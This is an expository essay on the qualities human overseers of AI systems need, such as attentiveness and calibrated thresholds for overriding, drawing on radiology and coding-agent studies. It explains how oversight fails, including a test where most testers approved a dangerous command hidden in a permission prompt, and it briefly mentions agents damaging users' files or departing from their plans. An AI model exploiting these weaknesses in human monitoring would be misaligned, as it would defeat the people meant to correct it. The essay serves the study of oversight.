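# The epistemic virtues and practical judgement that human overseers of AI need

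## What overseers of AI do, and what a virtue is

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers, air traffic services and software firms assign people to it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. An overseer has to notice a wrong output among many correct ones, trust their own assessment over that of a system that is usually right, and act, often within minutes. Rules and interfaces help, but much of the work seems to depend on the person. Philosophers call the personal qualities involved epistemic virtues and practical judgement. An epistemic virtue, often called an intellectual virtue, is a stable excellence in forming, checking and revising beliefs. Practical judgement is the ability to decide well in a particular case that rules do not settle. Which of these qualities an overseer needs depends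 on the job.

### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), adds that oversight works only if the overseer has access to the relevant facts, power over the system, self-control and intentions that fit the role.

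The word "deliberate" rules out accidental oversight. A nurse who happens to notice that a scan looks odd has done some good, but nobody gave her the task, trained her for it or told her whom to call. Gaube and colleagues also count oversight as effective only to the extent that it makes harms from the system rarer or less severe, so an overseer can work hard and still be ineffective.

One of their worked examples comes from radiology. A hospital uses an AI tool that marks regions on head CT scans that may show an acute haemorrhage, a bleed inside the skull, and attaches a probability score. A radiologist on duty reads the marked scan and signs a report, and a senior radiologist audits the results. The tool is known to do worse when the patient has moved or recently had surgery, and harmless calcium deposits can cause errors. A missed bleed may delay a referral to neurosurgery, while a false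 alarm may start a patient on the wrong treatment.

Monitoring an AI tool means looking for cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to act. It can fail because the cue never reaches the overseer (for example, the hospital's software hides the tool's confidence score), because she doesn't notice it, or because she misreads it. Intervening ranges from overriding a single output to suspending the tool. It requires authority and expertise, and Gaube and colleagues add willingness, by which they mean the overseer's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. Willingness is harder for a hospital to provide than authority, which it can grant in a memo.

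The work also splits into three layers. In the real-time layer, the radiologist on duty corrects the tool's output for the patient in front of her. In the systemic layer, the senior radiologist and the hospital's safety staff look for recurring errors across weeks of cases, and they can restrict the tool, have it retrained or take it out of use. In the compliance layer, regulators and compliance officers check that the hospital uses the tool within its approved purpose. Some failures are visible from only one layer. If the tool misses slightly more bleeds in one group of patients, nobody can see this in a single scan, and the senior radiologist has to find the pattern in the totals.

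Gaube and colleagues order the aims of oversight by how much they demand. The least demanding is handover, in which the radiologist takes over and reads alone when the tool fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the tool is still running and its wrong outputs have the same format as its right ones. Synergy is the hardest, because the overseer has to override wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone reliably enough that tool and radiologist together do better than either would separately. When synergy is the aim, the overseer's own mistakes also count, because rejecting a correct output (a false override) is a harm caused by oversight itself.

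### Overseers and approvers

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for almost anyone involved with an AI system. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting these people by what would happen if they did nothing. A person is a gate if no output could take effect without them, and a switch if the process would carry on but they could have stopped or changed it. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with an established scale of automation. At level five, a computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. The scale presents this as one more step of automation, but Baum and Laux think the person's role has changed in kind, from gate to switch.

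Their definition requires a human overseer to have the power to stop the AI, to be systematically prepared, and to be in a position to monitor the AI consciously and intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Someone who must click "approve" before each output takes effect, but does so without judging the output, is not an overseer in this sense.

An engineer who supervises a coding agent can shift from one role to the other within an hour. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, then edits files, runs commands and tests the result over many steps with little human input. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The agent pauses before certain steps and shows a permission request, and the engineer then acts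 as a gate.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115 more. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true level of care is probably lower. Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because most requests may deserve approval. They describe stronger evidence from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's remit.

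In the survey, 69.2% also said that they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found other ways of keeping control. Developers set limits in advance (one kept a list of things the agent must never delete), drafted plans with the agent and, above all, reviewed the code afterwards. They rarely watched the agent as it worked. This pattern may not hold everywhere, because 12 of the 17 worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, and the agents of 2025 ran shorter tasks than later ones.

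As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move from approving each action towards letting it run and interrupting it. Anthropic's figures, as reported by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, show that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt it more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as "a more refined sense of when oversight is required". That may be right, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

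A careful approver can also oversee. An engineer who reads each deletion command and refuses the bad one has prevented harm. Baum and Laux's distinction allows for this, because one person can hold both roles. The engineer acts as a gate when he clicks and as an overseer when he judges. But they see a conflict in combining the roles, because a person whose click keeps the work moving has become part of the process and may lose some of the distance needed to judge it. Where nobody else can do the frontline job, they recommend a further overseer who stands outside it, as the senior radiologist does for the colleague who signs the reports. That seems right, though the distinction then depends less on who has the button than on whether the person is prepared to judge and does so.

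Much of this judging has no visible effect. When the tool is right, a good overseer watches and does nothing, and the report goes out as it would have without her. Baum and Laux still count her as overseeing, because she would have stopped a wrong output. A bad overseer who does nothing leaves the same record. The two differ in what they would have done if the output had been wrong, and a virtue is this kind of fact about a person.

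### Virtue, skill, knowledge and temperament

Ohlhorst's *Virtues for AI* starts from a broad Aristotelian definition of a virtue as an excellent disposition. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, or to bring about a certain result, in a given kind of situation. Moral virtues such as justice and patience make someone morally excellent. Epistemic virtues make someone excellent at finding things out and at handling what others tell them. *Social Virtue Epistemology* (Alfano, Klein and de Ridder, 2022) gives open-mindedness, curiosity, intellectual courage and diligence in inquiry as examples, and lists dogmatism, gullibility and the need for immediate certainty among the vices. A radiologist overseeing an AI tool would be gullible if they accepted every mark it put on a scan, and would show a need for immediate certainty if they closed the case before looking at the earlier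 scans.

Knowledge, by contrast, is what the overseer has learned, such as that calcium deposits can look like blood, or that an agent's description of its work may not match the work. A person can know these things without acting on them.

A skill is a learned ability to do something well, such as spotting a faint bleed on a blurred scan. A person can have a skill without using it, as when a radiologist is too bored one Friday to look closely at her scans. Diligence, however, is partly an inclination to look closely, so someone who could do so but usually can't be bothered is not diligent.

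A personality trait is a stable tendency that distinguishes one person from another, and saying that someone has one is not in itself praise. A suspicious engineer, for example, will refuse some dangerous commands but also a great many harmless ones. Suspicion comes closer to a virtue when it follows the evidence, so that the engineer is more suspicious of a command that deletes files than of one that only reads them. Many practitioners at least aim for this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests.

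### Reliability and responsibility

Some philosophers would separate skill from virtue less firmly. Whether this distinction holds depends on what makes an epistemic disposition excellent, and virtue epistemologists have given two main answers.

Ohlhorst traces the reliabilist account to Ernest Sosa's 1980 essay "The Raft and the Pyramid", which treats an epistemic virtue as a disposition that reliably produces true beliefs. Sosa later refined this into the idea of a competence, the ability to succeed reliably at something when you try. Ohlhorst gives the example of a skilled archer, who reliably hits the target when she tries to, in the right circumstances. Her reasons for taking up archery don't matter. On this account, a good memory and a trained eye for bleeds are both virtues, and there is little difference between a skill and a virtue.

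Responsibilists hold that good motivation governs an epistemic virtue. A virtuous person's care for the truth shapes how they inquire. Ohlhorst traces this account, which is modelled on Aristotle's treatment of moral virtue, to work that Lorraine Code and James Montmarquet published in 1987. The motivation may guide the person while they acquire and maintain the disposition, or while they exercise it. So a radiologist who trained herself hard because she cared about patients could still have the virtue if she now checks scans largely from habit.

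Responsibilists disagree about how successful a virtue must be in achieving its aim. As Ohlhorst reports their views, Jason Baehr holds that the right aim must guide the disposition, but that the disposition need not reliably achieve it. Linda Zagzebski holds that a disposition that keeps failing to achieve its aim hardly deserves to be called a virtue.

### Two flawed overseers

Suppose two senior radiologists take turns at the audit. The first is nearly always right when she examines a scan, but she does so only when she feels like it, and she does not much care whether the tool harms anyone. The second goes through every scan, takes notes, and worries about the scans at home, but he has a poor eye and is often wrong.

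Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool misreads 20 scans in 1,000 and that the hospital amends its reports as the auditor directs. The diligent radiologist checks all 1,000. He catches 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly changes 5% of the 980 correct results, which is 49. The hospital ends up with 57 wrong results, nearly three times the 20 it would have had without an audit. The indifferent radiologist checks half of the scans, which contain 10 of the errors. She catches 9 of them and wrongly changes 1% of the correct results she checks, about 5. That leaves 16 wrong results. If she had checked the rest as accurately, there would have been 12.

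The hospital should not necessarily prefer her. If the tool's errors are all missed bleeds, and the auditors' wrong changes are all false alarms, then he leaves 8 bleeds unnoticed and she leaves 11. He is the better choice if one missed bleed is worse than about 15 false alarms, and for some bleeds it may be. Accuracy combines different kinds of error, so an overseer who errs towards alarm can be the right choice where misses do enough harm.

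Still, on Sosa's account only she has the virtue that matters for reading scans, and on Baehr's only he does. On Zagzebski's account, neither radiologist is virtuous.

Reliabilism identifies what is wrong with the diligent radiologist. His motives are fine, and more effort of the same kind will not help him. Engineers run into the same problem. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it then did, and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An engineer can study a plan carefully and still approve code that departs from it. He needs to check something other than the plan, and conscientiousness alone won't lead him to do that.

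The indifferent radiologist can still meet the reliabilist definition, for two reasons. First, a competence is an ability to succeed *when you try*, so she still has it on the afternoons when she doesn't try. Second, it is an ability to succeed *in the right circumstances*, which can change. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different. The tool starts to make new kinds of mistake, and she is less good at finding them because she trained on the old images. A radiologist who cared would discover this by reviewing her own misses, but the indifferent one has no reason to review hers.

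A reliabilist can reasonably reply that she is not reliable when judged over the whole job, including quiet afternoons and changes of scanner. On this view, caring about patients matters because it helps keep a person reliable. This fits how Gaube and colleagues measure oversight, which is by harms rather than motives. But the reply also concedes most of what an employer would want from responsibilism, because nobody can observe such broad reliability in advance. If the tool misreads 2% of scans, an audit of 250 scans will contain about five errors. An overseer who catches only 60% of errors has roughly an 8% chance of catching all five. With so few errors to judge by, an employer has reason to want evidence that an overseer cares about getting it right.

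Zagzebski's stricter version, which requires both good motives and success, is probably the right ideal for the role. But neither radiologist meets it, and whoever manages them needs to know how their failings differ. Steven Bland, in a chapter that Alfano and colleagues summarise, argues that changes within the person generally work best against failures of reliability, and changes in the surroundings against failures of responsibility. The diligent radiologist would therefore practise on scans with known answers. The indifferent one would have her job changed, perhaps so that a colleague reads her findings every week and asks about them.

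A hospital might instead pair the two to get both virtues from the team. The diligent radiologist could bring every scan he doubts to his sharp-eyed colleague, which would prevent many of his false alarms. But he would still miss the bleeds he never suspects, and she would still not trouble to report the pattern she notices in March. Pairing also creates a risk that each person will leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk for two appointed overseers when they applied their framework to an AI system that scores job interviews and wrote down who was responsible for what.

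## Keeping attention on a system that rarely fails

An overseer of a good AI tool spends most of the day confirming that nothing is wrong. If the tool misreads one scan in a hundred, a radiologist can read all morning without meeting an error, and she still has to check the next scan as if the tool might have misread it. Psychologists use the term vigilance for the capacity to keep up attention over a long period to catch rare, unpredictable events. Vigilance rises and falls within a single shift. Attentiveness lasts longer and is the better candidate for a virtue. An attentive person tends to look where a mistake would matter, and notices when her attention has slipped.

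Complacency is monitoring a system less than the risk warrants because the system has seemed reliable. Fatigue comes from long effort and goes away with rest, but a well-rested radiologist can still be complacent. Complacency also differs from automation bias, in which a person uses the system's output in place of their own search for information. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. If a tool marks a calcium deposit as a bleed and the radiologist agrees, she has shown automation bias. If it marks nothing and she skips her own search because it usually marks what is there, she has been complacent. The distinction is not sharp, since *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* traces both lapses to a lack of monitoring.

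### Why attention falls

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. Their accuracy dropped after the first half hour. Psychologists now call this decline over time the vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several later studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours.

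Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat staying attentive as part of the self-control that an overseer needs. But they also imagine someone whose job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. That overseer lacks the self-control the job demands, largely because of the job itself.

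People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* confirms in its review of the work. Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance tests with screening: Mackworth's signals disappeared almost at once, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. So blinking at the wrong moment does not fully explain the low-prevalence effect, as researchers call this rise in misses. Some of the misses happen because people get used to answering "absent" and press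 the key too soon by mistake. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

The effect seems to arise because people demand more evidence before they report a rare target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity raised this threshold, called the criterion, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity made no reliable difference to sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from everything else. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, which is a common sign of publication bias.

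Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. That feedback repeatedly confirmed that nothing was there. A hospital overseer may wait weeks to hear about a miss, if she hears at all, so laboratory figures may overstate how far her judgement shifts. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count borderline cases as targets. An overseer who did that would start rejecting acceptable outputs.

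### A thousand outputs with ten errors

If 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors, the errors are as rare as the targets in the rare condition of Wolfe and colleagues. An overseer would miss 0.7 of them on average at the study's miss rate for common targets, and 3 at its miss rate for rare targets.

The shift also has a benefit. Suppose that an overseer who misses 7% of errors also rejects 7% of correct outputs (an invented figure). Signal detection theory measures her sensitivity as

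d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Her hit rate is 93% and her false-alarm rate 7%, so d′ is 1.48 + 1.48, or about 2.95. If she keeps that sensitivity while her hit rate falls to 70%, her false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.8%. She then makes about 8 false overrides instead of 69, and her mistakes of both kinds drop from about 70 to about 11.

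Her stricter criterion therefore does more harm than good only if one missed error is worse than about 27 false overrides. That may be true of missed bleeds, but hardly of spelling mistakes in a chatbot's replies.

Some kinds of error may also be far rarer than the 1% average. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of trials from a phone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At that rate, an overseer would miss about seven of the ten errors if all were of kinds that rare. Players have less reason to be careful than people at work, but an AI tool's worst errors are often of kinds its overseer has hardly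 ever seen.

An overseer who cares will probably miss fewer rare errors than one who doesn't, but she will still miss more than she would if errors were common. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that about half of the cancers missed in breast screening may go unseen because they are rare. Its claim that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this effect looks slightly too pessimistic. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* reports that a person's own motivation reduces the effect, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward does too, although rarity mattered more than reward.

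### Learned carelessness

The low-prevalence effect can occur even in someone who looks at every output, whereas complacency makes people look less. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It can grow through what they call "learned carelessness." An overseer under pressure skips a check, nothing bad happens, and she finds the next check easier to skip.

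A low error rate makes it easy to fall into the habit of skipping checks. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an overseer who skips 50 checks has about a 60% chance of missing no errors. If she does miss one, she may never find out. She also finds fewer errors because she checks less, so the tool seems more reliable to her than it did when she was careful.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research showing that both experts and novices are more likely to become complacent when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment it reviews, people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, but they still did worse than when they performed the task by hand.

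### Whether complacency is a vice

In ordinary speech "complacent" is an accusation, and Kawall, in *On Complacency* (2006), treats complacency as a vice. He defines a complacent person as someone who culpably overestimates how well they are doing at something. This makes them too satisfied to feel enough need to keep up or improve, so they do too little. His example is a professor who has taught a course for years and no longer reads anything new for it because she believes the course is still good enough. She differs from an apathetic professor, who would not care whether it was, and from a weak-willed one, who would know she ought to do more and feel guilty.

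By this test, the indifferent senior radiologist is apathetic rather than complacent. A complacent overseer wants patients to be safe and believes she is already doing her part.

Kawall's definition concerns how people judge themselves, but an overseer's mistake usually starts with how she judges the machine. One of his cases, taken from the philosopher W. K. Clifford, connects the two. A shipowner sends an old ship full of emigrants to sea, reassuring himself that it has come home safely many times. Kawall calls this hypocritical complacency because the shipowner pushes his doubts aside. If he had never had doubts, it would be pure complacency. In both versions he overrates his own care of the ship because he has relied on its record instead of inspecting it. An overseer who thinks "it has been right all month" reasons in the same way.

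The word "culpably" matters because Kawall does not count people as complacent if they had no way of finding out that they were falling short. A radiologist whose accuracy fades in her second hour is not complacent if nobody has told her about the vigilance decrement. The charge is fairer if she knows about it and can take a break but doesn't. Her employer may share the blame, as people argued Uber did with its safety driver after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

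The opposing view is that checking a reliable system less often is rational, because attention is limited and an overseer who fully scrutinized every output would finish very little. The definition of complacency that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* draws from the literature is compatible with this view. Under that definition, a person monitoring an automated system is complacent only if they check it less often than is optimal, or below "a normative rate", and failures follow. Applying the definition therefore requires first deciding how often the person should have checked. A missed error is not enough to show complacency, since some errors will get through unless the person checks everything.

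A check is worth making when p × q × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the time or money the check takes. Suppose that one agent command in 1,000 would do damage, that a careful look catches nine in ten of these, and that each look takes 30 seconds. If the damage would take 20 hours to repair, each look saves about 65 seconds of repair time on average, so it is worth making. If the damage would take ten minutes to repair, each look saves only about half a second, so an engineer makes better use of his time by letting such commands through unchecked.

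But the rule requires a value for p, and a complacent overseer bases hers on outputs she never examined. Careful checks do support an estimate, though it takes many of them. A tool that is wrong 1% of the time will still get 300 outputs in a row right about one time in twenty. Outputs that nobody complained about are much weaker evidence, because a missed bleed and a healthy scan can look the same in the hospital's records for weeks.

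An overseer who samples sensibly, unlike one who neglects the task, can say what her sampling rate is and why. She picks outputs in a way that doesn't depend on how busy she is, looks properly at the ones she picks, and checks more after a software update or a change of scanner. A neglectful overseer more often glances at everything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest some measurable signs of neglect, such as review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, or that doesn't rise as the agent's work grows more complex. They warn that collecting such data is workplace surveillance. The signs are also ambiguous, since people also get faster when they know their work well.

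An overseer may drift into checking one output in ten without ever thinking about it, and that may happen to be the right rate. She is not complacent by the psychologists' definition, because she monitors often enough, but she probably is by Kawall's, because she had no good grounds for being satisfied. An employer should use Kawall's definition here, since nothing in her habits would make her check more if the tool got worse.

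### Approving what an AI agent does

An engineer supervising a coding agent usually has his own task to finish, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under that condition. The agent interrupts him with dozens of permission requests, nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

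Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are able to refuse. The contrast is at most weak evidence that they approve permission requests without paying attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

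Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier, which it sells as part of Claude Code, and the testers' own files were not at risk. People guarding their own work might do better, but they would have to do much better to be a dependable safeguard. At the testers' rate, eight or nine of the ten errors in the earlier example would pass.

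Fatigue explains only part of this result. Even early in a session, five in six testers approved the dangerous command. They also did far worse than the people searching for rare targets in the laboratory, who knew what they were looking for. Nobody had told the testers that the study was about their approvals, and most seem to have treated the requests as interruptions from the start. Salerno and colleagues likewise caution that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

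Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine however carefully the user reads it, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

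Attentiveness to one part of the work does not seem to carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits Kawall's definition, under which a person can be complacent about one project and conscientious about another. The careful reviewers had learned to look for danger in the code, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace there.

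Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. The survey can't show why, but knowing about incidents is unlikely to make anyone careless. Perhaps people who follow the news about agents also hand more work to them, in ways the questions about use did not capture.

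Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of code changes, reported fewer unexamined approvals for four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

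## Telling correct outputs from wrong ones

An overseer relies on an AI appropriately when she accepts its correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. She may fail to do this because she can't tell them apart, or because she can do so quite well but overrides the AI too readily or not readily enough. More practice at reading scans, for example, might help with the first problem but do little for the second.

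### Sensitivity and the threshold for overriding

In signal detection theory, the first problem is low sensitivity (d′) and the second is a badly placed threshold, or criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models acting as overseers, and it fits human overseers too. Overriding a wrong output counts as a hit and overriding a correct one counts as a false alarm, so an overseer who overrides wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero.

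A threshold can be stated as odds. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint grey patch on a scan where the tool reported nothing. If such patches turn up nine times as often on scans that the tool has misread as on scans that it has read correctly, the evidence against the output is 9 to 1. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best threshold follows from the frequency of signals and the costs of each mistake. For an overseer, the standard formula is

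β* = (1 − p)/p × F/M,

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, F is the harm of a false override and M is the harm of leaving a wrong output in place. If one output in ten is wrong and both mistakes do equal harm, she should override when the evidence is stronger than 9 to 1.

The table applies this to an overseer with a sensitivity of 2 (an invented figure) who sees 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

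| Evidence she needs before overriding | Errors corrected | False overrides | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 84 | 143 | 159 |
| 4 to 1 | 62 | 41 | 79 |
| 9 to 1 | 46 | 16 | 70 |
| 30 to 1 | 24 | 3 | 79 |

Her skill is the same in every row. With the lowest threshold she catches the most errors but does more harm than good, because more results end up wrong than the 100 that would have been wrong without her. At her best threshold she misses more than half of the errors. This is the best she can do with her skill, though it looks negligent to anyone who counts only the misses. If a missed error did nine times the harm of a false override, the right threshold would be 1 to 1.

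Her accuracy is also the same at 4 to 1 and 30 to 1, although she misses 38 errors at 4 to 1 and 76 at 30 to 1. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions for mostly measuring how accurate people are and how often they agree with the system. An employer can't tell from either measure where an overseer has set her threshold.

### How many false overrides are too many

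An employer can check whether oversight helps without estimating the overseer's sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the overseer corrects 60 of them. Forty errors remain, and each false override adds one. Oversight therefore reduces errors only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 60 of the 900 correct outputs, or about 6.7%.

Now suppose the system errs on only 20 outputs and she corrects 12, which is the same 60%. The limit drops to 12 false overrides among 980 correct outputs, or 1.2%. In general, if she corrects a share h of the errors, her false-override rate must stay below

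p × h/(1 − p).

To correct 60% of the errors and stay within the limit, she needs a sensitivity of about 1.75 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the better one. An overseer whose sensitivity stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful when the system is upgraded. The diligent senior radiologist described earlier caught 12 of 20 errors, but he also made 49 false overrides, about four times the limit.

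The calculation assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it. This is true if the only possible answers are "bleed" and "no bleed", but often false for code, because an engineer who rejects a faulty change may write another faulty one. If only four in five of the overseer's replacements are right, her 60 overrides of wrong outputs correct 48, and the limit falls to 48 in 900, or 5.3%. The calculation also assumes that every false override turns a correct result into a wrong one. If she instead sends the doubtful scan to a colleague, a false override may waste only ten minutes, and she can tolerate many of them.

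### Automation bias and undue distrust

An overseer who relies on the system's output instead of looking for information herself may follow wrong advice. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls this automation bias, and uses the same term when she fails to act because nothing prompted her. Wickens and colleagues attribute the second error to complacency. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make both errors more likely.

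An overseer can lean towards a good system's answer without being biased. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person who works with a classifier does best with two thresholds. A radiologist, for example, should report a bleed on weaker evidence if the tool has marked one, and ask for stronger evidence if it hasn't. She goes wrong if she leans further than the tool's accuracy warrants, or if she stops gathering evidence of her own. She could correct the first fault by overriding the tool more readily, but that wouldn't fix the second, because without her own evidence she would be overriding it at random.

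In the experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

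That gap overstates the damage done by wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from the help that correct ones gave. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* separates the help from the damage by comparing people's readings of X-ray images before and after they saw AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 points, almost as much as the whole group, but lost 9.6, twice as much, so expertise seems to protect people mainly against bad advice.

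People can also distrust an AI too much and reject advice they had good reason to accept. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of how AI affects people's view of their own competence, describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to rely on the AI too little. An employer who responds to automation bias by telling everyone to be more suspicious may therefore make some overseers worse at their job.

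### When people and AI decide together

The largest body of evidence on how often people get the balance right comes from experiments that measured a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the combinations did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

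The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

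They illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Per 1,000 reviews, they spoiled 40 more of the AI's answers than they corrected. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Per 1,000 pictures, they corrected 170 more of the AI's answers than they spoiled.

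The hotel result is what one would expect from people who act on weak evidence. A review is either fake or genuine, so when a person and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the person is right 55% of the time, the system is right 73% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of each other, the system is right in 69% of the disagreements. The person should therefore accept the system's answer unless they have a special reason for confidence about a particular review.

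The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the figures. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, address the second comparison, and without outliers the loss shrinks to −0.20. The intervals of the two analyses overlap, so they don't show that people have become worse at working with AI. The automated pipeline may also have introduced mistakes that the researchers did not find when they checked 30 papers at each stage.

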